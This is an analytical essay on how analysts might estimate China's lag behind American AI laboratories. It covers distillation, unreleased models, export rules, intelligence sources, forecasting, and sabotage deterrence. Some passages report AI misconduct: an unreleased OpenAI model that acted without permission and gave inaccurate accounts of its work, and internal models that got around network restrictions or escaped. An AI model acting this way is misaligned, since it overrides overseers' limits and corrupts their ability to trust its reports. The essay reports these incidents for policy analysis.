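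Sceptics answered that there hadn't been time. In Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute argues that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. He counts from 1 July, but Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June, so Moonshot had up to 37 days. That is far too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but it may be long enough to add Fable's answers to the last stage of training.

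The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found K3 introducing itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. This is good evidence that K3 trained on text written by Claude, though it is weak evidence of how much K3 gained from doing so. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute told Punto Informatico that distillation mainly transfers a model's style, which is why a distilled model can claim to be Claude. He thinks Fable's level of performance requires reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which would be too slow and expensive to run through a competitor's paid service.

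Zvi seems about right that distillation from Claude, probably largely Fable, clearly explains part of K3's performance but nowhere near all of it. K3 sits exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, and Zvi attributes many of its gains to its size.

### Telling copying from independent progress

Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Mahmood thinks a regular cycle of extraction and release explains such a steady lag better than independent innovation does. But a shortage of chips alone would also produce a steady lag. If one side has five times the effective compute of the other, and both sides' compute grows twelvefold a year, the follower trails by 12 × ln(5) ÷ ln(12), or just under eight months, for as long as those numbers hold. Real lags have been close to that. The figures are illustrative, but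 they show that a steady lag can't settle whether extraction is the cause.

Skills that a rival could not easily have extracted from another developer's model are more informative. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The House committees report that in September, five months after Mythos Preview's release, an American developer found the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) comparable to it at building complete software exploits. Z.ai can hardly have collected millions of answers from a model it couldn't buy. It may have learned from GPT-5.5, which was also strong at hacking and which the agencies say Z.ai distilled, though the public versions of such models refuse many of the relevant requests. On balance, this suggests that Z.ai has independent ability, at least in this field.

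Planted markers could directly test whether a rival trained on a developer's outputs. The agencies advise developers to vary their answers to suspicious accounts, for example by introducing stylistic inconsistencies, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies can send such accounts to weaker models without telling them. A developer could also put a rare, harmless habit into those answers only, then look for it in the rival's next release. Finding it would show that the rival used the data. To learn how much the data helped, analysts would still need to see how the rival's progress changes when the supply stops.

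That experiment has started, though not cleanly. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently begun sharing information to detect extraction. K3 followed in July with a lag no longer than usual, so either the defences let some extraction through or extraction mattered less than the agencies believe. American companies have since tightened their safeguards, but Washington also restricted rented chips in November, so either change could explain a longer lag in 2027. The clearest evidence will probably come from models released before mid-February, while existing rentals are still in their grace period.

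If extraction doubles a developer's efficiency, losing it should widen the lag only once, by about three months at twelvefold annual growth. A developer that can only copy would instead fall another month behind every month. Anthropic predicts something closer to the second case, since it thinks that blocking both extraction and illicit compute could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It doesn't show how it reached that range, and it competes with the companies it wants blocked. Chan, who supports preventing the campaigns, thinks distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and points to Chinese methods that American researchers recognise as real innovations.

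Distillation can greatly distort an estimate of a rival's know-how, because the formula counts distilled skill as algorithmic efficiency. A rival that copies heavily will therefore look more inventive than it is. It would also struggle to overtake the leader, because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

### Months, or longer

The dated cases suggest that a method competitors know about spreads within two to seven months. This sample is seriously biased, because outsiders can only date the secrets that came out. Competitors also knew to look for o1's method because OpenAI was selling the result, and knowing that something works is often the most useful information. A laboratory that quietly uses a better method to make training cheaper gives its competitors no such hint.

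Anthropic gives another reason to expect algorithmic advances to stay secret: finding them takes experiments that need compute, so the developer with more chips finds more of them. It describes algorithmic gains as a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. The argument is plausible for methods that help only in very large training runs, which a rival with less compute couldn't test even if it read about them. It is less convincing for something like GRPO, which a company with modest resources invented and published. Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models private, according to Anthropic, and American ones already publish little about training. Language models that read every Chinese paper will still miss advances that laboratories don't publish.

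An analyst can at least set an upper limit on the hidden advantage. If a laboratory keeps all its efficiency gains secret and nobody else finds any of them, its advantage is the yearly growth factor raised to the power of months of secrecy ÷ 12. Seven months of complete secrecy gives an advantage of 1.9 times at threefold yearly growth and 2.8 times at sixfold. Two years gives 9 and 36 times. Other laboratories do rediscover such gains, so the real figures should be lower, and a hidden tenfold advantage would require either very long secrecy or a single exceptional discovery.

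The American government could measure how long algorithmic advances stay secret by asking American AI laboratories for a list of the methods they kept secret in, say, 2024, and checking how many had appeared in other developers' papers or open-weight models by 2026. The laboratories would be reluctant to hand over such a list.

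## Judging models a rival has not released

A developer can keep a finished model to itself, so tests of its public models give only a lower bound on its capabilities. If a developer finishes a model every three months and releases each one six weeks later, its staff have a better model than the public about half the time. Even after release, safeguards may make the public version weaker than the one staff use. The developer can also set many copies to work on one problem for days, which few customers would pay for.

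Because both sides hold models back, an analyst has to correct the lag between release dates:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a Chinese model is released seven months after the American model it matches. If the American developer held its model for six weeks before release and the Chinese developer held its model for two weeks, the real lag is eight months. If the Chinese developer held its model for four months, the real lag is only four and a half months.

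### Four American models

Anthropic, unusually, has published the date when its staff first got Mythos Preview, which was six weeks before it announced the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of its tests, the company first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's systems. Anthropic's partners could use the model only for cybersecurity.

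Until late March, a foreign analyst who relied on Anthropic's publications would not have known about Mythos Preview, because the strongest model in the company's latest risk report was Opus 4.6. On 26 March, Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a public data store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. The draft described a fully trained model, larger than Opus, with "dramatically higher scores" in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). The leak came 30 days after staff got the model and 12 days before Anthropic announced it. An analyst could tell from the leak that the American frontier had moved, but not how far. Extending the trend of earlier models would have given too low an estimate, because Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above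 that trend.

People outside the partner programme had to wait until 9 June for a model about as strong, Fable 5, so their delay was fifteen weeks instead of six. The frontier usually gains about four points in fifteen weeks, almost as much as the gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5 in July.

OpenAI talked about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra* relays a report that Sam Altman had demonstrated the model to politicians and regulators in Washington, and that it could coordinate several agents over long periods. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI counts a model as critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A rival could thus have known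 roughly how good Astra was at hacking almost four weeks before the release began on 3 September. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Tests of the public version would still have understated Astra's hacking skill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests when testers tried to trick it into helping with hacking. OpenAI reserved the most advanced capabilities for a small group of testers. The paper also mentions large training runs for "future versions of Astra", one of which OpenAI had restarted on 28 August. A careful reader therefore knew, two days before the first customers got Astra, that a successor was in training.

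That successor may have been GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also better at completing complex tasks, and that OpenAI is still refining the underlying model. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its products would have missed this model, unless perhaps they noticed that a later Astra model was numbered 6.2. That would have been a weak clue, because companies also skip numbers for other reasons.

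Outsiders know the fourth model only from its mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, so outsiders could have inferred its existence several weeks before the manuscripts appeared. OpenAI had revealed internal models this way before. In First Proof, a contest of ten unpublished research problems, it claimed that an unreleased model had solved six, then reduced the number to five (eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*). In May it announced that an internal model had solved a geometry problem open since 1946. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem* notes that this came days before OpenAI was expected to file for a stock market listing, which gave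 the company a reason to publicise it.

The manuscripts are better evidence than most announcements. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so a foreign mathematician can verify them without using the model. OpenAI warns that the other results could contain errors. Even the verified proofs set only a lower bound on the model's ability, and only in mathematics. They don't show how many problems the model failed to solve or how much compute it used.

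| Model | When staff got it | First public evidence | When outsiders could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February | 26 March, leaked draft | 7 April, partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | not disclosed | by 7 August, OpenAI's notice | 3 September, in stages |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | not disclosed | 28 September, press report | never |
| Mathematics model | not disclosed | September, mathematical claim | not by 6 October |

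An analyst with only one starting date can measure only one of these delays in full. Even counting the hidden models is difficult. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model other than GPT-6.1 Astra had got around its network restrictions during training. It may have been the mathematics model or another one.

### Chinese releases are becoming less open

Chinese developers have mostly released their models quickly and published the weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written just after Kimi K3 came out in July, describes Zhipu's usual practice as an excited post on social media followed within hours by the weights. Publishing the weights helped Chinese companies win trust abroad. Quick releases also let foreign testers assume that the public models were close to the best the companies had.

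That assumption is getting weaker, because some Chinese developers now keep models closed to earn money from them and the government is drafting controls. On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export they ban or license. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs have reached only about a fifth of the calculation threshold, but four models, including K3, exceed the parameter threshold.

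The draft would still exempt technology already in the public domain, and open-source releases may qualify for automatic approval, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary. Foreigners could keep using restricted models over the internet, but a developer would need a licence to install one on machines abroad. The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 20 November Akin still described the measure as a proposal.

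One part of the rule already applies, and since 16 October exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. Beijing may therefore learn about strong models before foreign analysts do. Developers also have a reason to release large models before the rule is final, which could make the lag look shorter for a few months and longer afterwards. Zhipu's delayed flagship is large enough to fall under the rule, though no source links the delay to the rule.

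The ministries also propose to ban exports of high-performance AI agents used in defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure. They evidently expect such agents to exist, but most governments would restrict these exports too.

Foreign analysts have also lost a smaller source of evidence. Zhipu used to keep a public list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model. It has removed the list and now directs readers to state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

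### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

In June Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk outlined three scenarios for what Beijing might do with it. In the first, the developer publishes the weights as usual, and Beijing tightens the rules only for later models. In the second, ministries and large state companies get the model first, then trusted private firms, and the public gets a weakened version months later. In the third, the government keeps the full model for its own use, including hacking, and the developer sells the public a weaker one.

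| Writer | Open release | State first, then wider | Kept secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan argues that openness brings Beijing only diffuse benefits, such as good publicity, while the security services would suffer concentrated harm if anyone could download a powerful hacking tool. Lily doubts that the party would expect state control to produce better models than private companies already have. Irene points to China's history of secret projects, including its nuclear weapons programme and the hidden industrial cities Mao built in western China. She thinks a model is easier to hide than a factory because no outsider knows how busy Chinese chips are.

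Rough arithmetic supports her point about compute. Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations would take about 40,000 H100s running for three months at a third of their maximum speed. Those chips would be around 2% of the number ChinaTalk counts inside China, far less than the uncertainty in the count, and the training could run in a publicly known data centre.

Irene concedes that people are harder to hide than chips. China has few star researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. She therefore expects the state to absorb part of an existing company instead of building a secret laboratory from scratch.

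So far, events look most like the first scenario, at least for hacking. Zhipu published the weights of the model that an American developer found comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. In November, Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reported that a Moonshot model was only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one hacking benchmark, although Moonshot had removed dangerous hacking material from its training data. That month's World Internet Conference, co-hosted by China's internet regulator, also had open source as its main theme. In general ability, however, Chinese models are still months behind Mythos Preview, so the full test hasn't come yet. The October draft would move China towards the second scenario.

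None of this rules out a secret model alongside the public ones. Irene gave that outcome 45% "even though we won't find out", so her forecast is hard to check. But if companies were keeping the dangerous version for the state, as in the third scenario, their public models should be unusually weak at hacking relative to their general ability. The Zhipu and Moonshot results suggest the opposite, which is modest evidence against that scenario.

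American officials may give too much weight to the possibility of a secret Chinese advantage. Qian argues that many people in Washington still fear one that the benchmarks miss, and that this fear comes more from anxiety than from evidence.

### Indirect signs and their innocent explanations

A cluster that runs at full power for months with no model released may be training a secret one, but it may also be serving customers, running small experiments or repeating a failed run. Low power use doesn't necessarily mean slow progress. OpenAI paused some of its largest training runs in August, and someone watching its power consumption could have concluded that the company was struggling, though it released its strongest model a few weeks later.

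Researchers who join a secret project may stop publishing and disappear from their employer's website. Language models can track thousands of authors and flag those who stop publishing, but most will have ordinary reasons, such as a new job, a start-up or an employer that no longer publishes. If 2,000 researchers publish regularly and 5% stop each year for such reasons, that is 100 people a year. Another 30 who joined a secret project might go unnoticed unless they all worked on the same subject or left the same team. A drop in job advertisements is also weak evidence. Chinese laboratories are hiring more selectively as they mature, according to a report in the Chinese outlet LatePost that Colville cites.

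A burst of strong results in mathematics, chip design or biology can point to a better unreleased model, as it did at OpenAI. But the company may have saved up a year's work to publish before a share sale, or its researchers may have used a public model with far more compute and expert help than usual.

Attackers who suddenly exploit many previously unknown software flaws may have a private model, but they could also be using a public one, including one built by the other side. Nolan mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. An analyst who saw only the attacks might have wrongly concluded that China had built the model. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview may also be finding old break-ins, which would raise the number of known attacks even if the attackers had changed nothing.

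Officials sometimes change their language after seeing a secret test result. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a rare article on six dangers of AI that named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He was more likely worried about American models China couldn't inspect than reacting to similar abilities that Chinese testers had seen in a model of their own. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) had already described this fear in August, and Chen's article appeared shortly before Xi Jinping's summit with Trump, when Beijing had reason to stress the danger.

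### Intercepts, break-ins and informants

Secret collection can provide direct evidence about unreleased models. Intercepted messages might mention a model's name, test scores or planned release date, and the pattern of who contacts whom can show that a project exists even when the messages are encrypted. An agency that breaks into a laboratory's network might read the internal test reports. If it copied the weights, it could test the model as it would any open-weight model, though taking them would be far more provocative than reading a message. An informant could explain why a developer is holding a model back, which test scores don't show, but may know only one part of the project and may exaggerate to please whoever is paying.

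The public knows little about how agencies use AI on this material. In 2015 The Intercept, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA could turn phone calls into rough transcripts and search them. Neither that report nor the *New York Times* story about models that sort intercepts gives an error rate, so outsiders can't judge how reliable assessments based on these tools are.

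Transcription errors matter less for finding relevant calls than for taking numbers from them. Suppose software gets one word in ten wrong, at random. If a caller says a model's name five times, the chance that the transcript misses it every time is one in 100,000, so a search for the name can still find the call. But a test score mentioned once has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and "four" and "ten" sound alike in some Mandarin accents, so an analyst should listen to the recording before using a number from it. Errors also aren't always random, since software may get an unfamiliar code name wrong every time.

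One project can also look like two in translated and sorted intercepts. For example, Anthropic's leaked draft used both Mythos and Capybara as names for what was apparently the same model, so a program that counted names would have found two secret American models.

### What better laboratory security hides

Better security closes off many of these sources. Anthropic's leak happened because its publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. The company blocked public access after Fortune alerted it. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company accidentally published Claude Code's source code days later. A foreign agency could have learned from both mistakes without breaking into anything.

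OpenAI tightened its controls in August because it feared what Astra might do. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted network access, and strengthened the protection and encryption of the model's weights. These measures also make spying harder, and they should lead to fewer incidents like the one on 20 September, when the public learned of an unreleased model only because an agent escaped.

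A government that wants to lock down its own laboratories must expect its rivals to lock down theirs. Each side will then depend more on what the other chooses to publish. American developers have described several unreleased models and the incidents they caused. Colville points out that Chinese rules require companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Beijing could therefore learn of an escaped agent in a Chinese laboratory without Washington hearing about it.

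## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Laboratories are disclosing less, so analysts have to combine incomplete sources that often disagree. They should start by writing down an exact question with a date, such as how many months the best finished Chinese model trailed the best finished American one on 1 December 2026. "Is China catching up?" is too vague, because no later event could prove the answer wrong.

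Next they list the possible answers and decide how probable each seemed before they looked at the evidence. Then they estimate a likelihood for each piece of evidence, which is the chance of seeing it if a given answer were true. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Lag between finished models | Starting probability | Likelihood of the test results | Likelihood of the chip counts | Product | Final probability |
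| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 4 months | 25% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 2.5% |
| 4 to 10 months | 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 75% |
| Over 10 months | 25% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.045 | 22.5% |

The analyst multiplies across each row, then divides each product by the sum of the three products, 0.2. Tests of released models put the lag at six or seven months. That result would be surprising if the true lag were under four months, because Chinese developers would have to be hiding models much better than the ones they release. The large American advantage in chips makes a long lag somewhat more likely.

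Suppose the analyst then reads two more articles that put the lag at about seven months, one from ChinaTalk and one from The Cipher Brief (*The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*). If she treats each as a new test result, the probability of the middle answer rises from 75% to 93%. But both articles take the figure from Epoch AI, so her estimate should stay at 75%.

The analysts should publish all three probabilities and the likelihoods behind them, so that a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the calculation. They should also record in advance what would change their minds. Zhipu's co-founder promised that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview before the end of 2026. If one does, the lag behind Mythos Preview will be under nine months. If none has by June 2027, the lag will have passed fourteen months, and the analysts should move probability to the bottom row.

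### Errors that sources share

Averaging several estimates makes the result more accurate only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose two estimates each have a typical log error of *s*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The error of their average is:

*s* × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

If *s* is 0.5, each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.65. The table applies this to a central estimate of 600,000 smuggled chips.

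| What the analyst has | Log error | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One estimate | 0.50 | 264,000 to 1.37 million |
| Two estimates, independent errors | 0.35 | 335,000 to 1.07 million |
| Two estimates, correlation 0.8 | 0.47 | 275,000 to 1.31 million |
| Ten estimates, correlation 0.8 | 0.45 | 285,000 to 1.26 million |

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between estimates of smuggled chips, but it must be high because several of the published estimates have so much in common.

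| Estimates that appear to agree | What they share | Section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggled chips: CNAS, ChinaTalk, Epoch AI | ranges for sellers and sales, press investigations, the Supermicro case | Estimating smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| Huawei's output: SemiAnalysis, ChinaTalk | probably one source for the number of 910C chips | Counting chips bought legally or made at home |
| A lag of about seven months: Epoch AI, ChinaTalk, The Cipher Brief | Epoch AI's index | Testing the models a rival has released |
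| Speed-up at Anthropic: Anthropic, METR | Anthropic's internal scores | Measuring one's own laboratories first |

Agreement between sources that fail for different reasons is worth more. CAISI's private tests, for example, don't depend on anybody's chip count.

### AI as a forecaster

Language models could do some of this work, because assigning probabilities to uncertain events is forecasting, and researchers have compared AI forecasters with people. They usually report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

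The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, some of the test's questions come from prediction markets and others are generated automatically from databases. In 2024, according to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast.

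The gap has since closed or nearly closed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claims that its own system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this benchmark. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reached a similar conclusion about several systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Two months later an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and others came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

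There are good reasons to discount the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that new AI systems are compared with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. Dominus (2026) found a more basic problem with the questions taken from markets, for which the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price. Of 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none reliably beat it.

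Metaculus's own contest is a fairer comparison, since people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals still took the top four individual places. In the second quarter of 2025, they had beaten the bots by 20 points.

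AI forecasters are also less reliable at judging their own uncertainty, and a published range depends on that judgment. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, only a little better than answering 50% every time. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company admits the systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability. Governments also want to know what would happen if they acted, for example how much a chip ban would lengthen the lag. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

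These tests use questions that can be settled within weeks or months, often with a market price available, and none concerns a fact that a government is hiding. The public may never learn how good China's best secret model is. An agency could still score AI forecasters against its own analysts on related questions that will be settled, such as whether Moonshot will release Kimi K4 before March. After fifty such questions, it would know whether to trust the software on that subject.

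### Combining analysts, and copies of one model

Suppose five analysts each say there is a 70% chance that a rival has an unreleased model better than any public one, and each started from 50%. If all five read the same intercept, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. If each relied on separate evidence, it should be close to 99%, because each multiplies the odds by 7/3 and (7/3)⁵ is about 69. Whoever combines the forecasts therefore has to know which analyst read what. Software is well suited to tracking this because it can log every document an analyst opens and calculate the overlap.

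There is little evidence yet on how well a language model would combine analysts' judgements. In ForecastBench's 2024 results, the best model improved when given the crowd's forecast, but only enough to match the general public.

Adding more AI forecasters doesn't reliably help. In the Metaculus contest, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, and every team of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. Weak bots probably explain much of this. Bots built on the same few models may also have made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

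An agency that runs a hundred agents on one model might not notice when they all make the same mistake. Suppose the model reads a Chinese term in a tender as "computing cluster" when the term refers to a swarm of drones. If only a few agents made this mistake at random, a majority vote would correct it. But if the model has learned the wrong meaning, all hundred agents will agree, and the agency will become more confident in the wrong answer.

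Combining models from several companies should improve the estimate, since the strongest forecasting systems do this, according to Hindustan Times. But an agency can't assume that the models' errors are independent. Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, so it has probably learned some of Claude's mistakes. To measure the overlap, an agency can give both models the same questions with known answers. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 16%, the correlation between their errors is 0.75, and the second model adds little.

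### A rival that knows the method

Governments have started to buy these systems. Mantic, a British company that sells AI forecasts, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A rival may be able to buy the same product, test misleading documents on it, and publish only those that change the forecast.

A rival that knows how analysts combine their evidence would plant false information where several estimates would pick it up. One convincing fake leak to a newspaper could change three smuggling estimates at once, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

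The possibility of deception weakens evidence even when the analyst can't tell whether a particular document is fake. Suppose a leaked memo reports that a laboratory's model has failed in training. If such a memo would surface 30% of the time when the model has failed and 5% of the time when it hasn't, the memo multiplies the odds of failure by six. Suppose also that a rival whose model is fine would plant a fake memo 20% of the time. The chance of seeing a memo when the model hasn't failed then rises from 5% to 24%, and the memo multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.25.

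Analysts also have to judge whether a rival would want to seem ahead or behind. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to look strong. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold expects governments of AI developers to do the opposite, because a state that fears sabotage has reason to seem further behind than it is. Beijing may have both motives, so it could boast about its published models while understating what it keeps secret.

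An agency can protect itself by keeping at least one source secret and out of the public estimate. If that source and the public ones begin to diverge after the agency publishes its method, the rival may be responding to the method.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on the decision it informs. ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100e could be wrong by a factor of two and still show that China has much less compute than the United States, which is most of what an official drafting export controls needs to know. A network defender preparing for a rival's next models can plan with an estimate of the rival's lag that is accurate to within a few months. A government considering an attack on a particular project needs to know what that project is doing now.

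In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments will face that choice. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people in nearly every field, could dominate all others. Rival states would therefore sabotage a project that seemed close to giving one state that control, first through covert interference, then open cyberattacks and finally missiles. If every government expects this, none should try for sole control. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people.

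Arnold objects that governments can't observe one another's progress reliably enough for this to work. Chips and data centres are poor guides because better algorithms can matter as much, as DeepSeek showed. A breakthrough may also come too fast for spies to report, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying may provoke the rival, since an agency that can monitor a project can also steal from it. Arnold is equally worried about false alarms. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

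Simple arithmetic shows how dangerous this could be. A government that compares only expected costs should attack when the probability of a dangerous project exceeds

*W* / (*W* + *M*)

where *W* is the cost of wrongly attacking a harmless project and *M* the cost of missing a dangerous one. If officials think that a missed project would be 20 times worse, they should attack at any probability above 4.8%. In the data-centre section, an analyst who began at 10% and searched with a 30% chance of detection was still at 7.6% after finding nothing. By this rule the government would attack even though its search had found nothing.

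*Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) made a related criticism four months before Arnold. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a red line that the other side can monitor and a threat that outweighs the possible gain, and finds that MAIM struggles with both. AI takes over research gradually, so there is no clear moment when a laboratory crosses the line, and a rival can always go a little further without justifying an attack. Models that get better at programming in general also get better at AI research, so even a developer that isn't aiming for a recursion may approach one.

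Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It prefers earlier red lines that outsiders can see, such as limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centres. Analysts can measure chip production and data centres best, though such limits would also delay the benefits of advanced AI.

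Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They argue that talks, a known ladder of escalation and agreed inspections would be safer than letting each side panic alone. They point out that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. They also deny that red lines must be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be.

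Their first point is fair, because governments would fear a rival's secret project even if nobody had named the doctrine. But it doesn't answer Arnold's question of whether a government could tell a recursion from ordinary research. The evidence from American laboratories suggests that it couldn't, at least from outside. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, and its estimate of how much faster the company was improving still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign agency would have much less information. Inspections might provide what it lacks, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to persuade states to accept inspections, so deterrence has to work for some time before they begin.

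### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Governments also use estimates of the lag to decide how much they can slow their own developers without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But he warns, in a passage quoted by Qian, that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He wants to keep the lead as large as possible to leave room for slowing down.

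Others draw the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

The lead also depends on what people measure.

| Kind of lead | Size | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between released models of equal ability | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, counting models held back | about 9 months | ChinaTalk |
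| What the difference in compute alone should produce | about 13 months | Institute for Progress |
| Total AI compute | 9 to 1 | Parrack |

ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's figure because American developers wait longer to release models, but the two months is its writer's own estimate. The Institute for Progress starts from a compute advantage of about 16 to 1 for the leading American laboratories and estimates that distillation lets China close half of the resulting lead. That leaves a lead of about six and a half months, close to the test results. The match isn't strong confirmation, because there is little evidence for calibrating the distillation estimate.

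The combined estimate depends heavily on the comparison of compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that one leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, a ratio of 16 corresponds to a lead of 13 months, and a ratio of 3.5 to only six. At the smaller ratio, compute explains most of the lag that tests show, leaving little for distillation to explain. An older conversion, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years.

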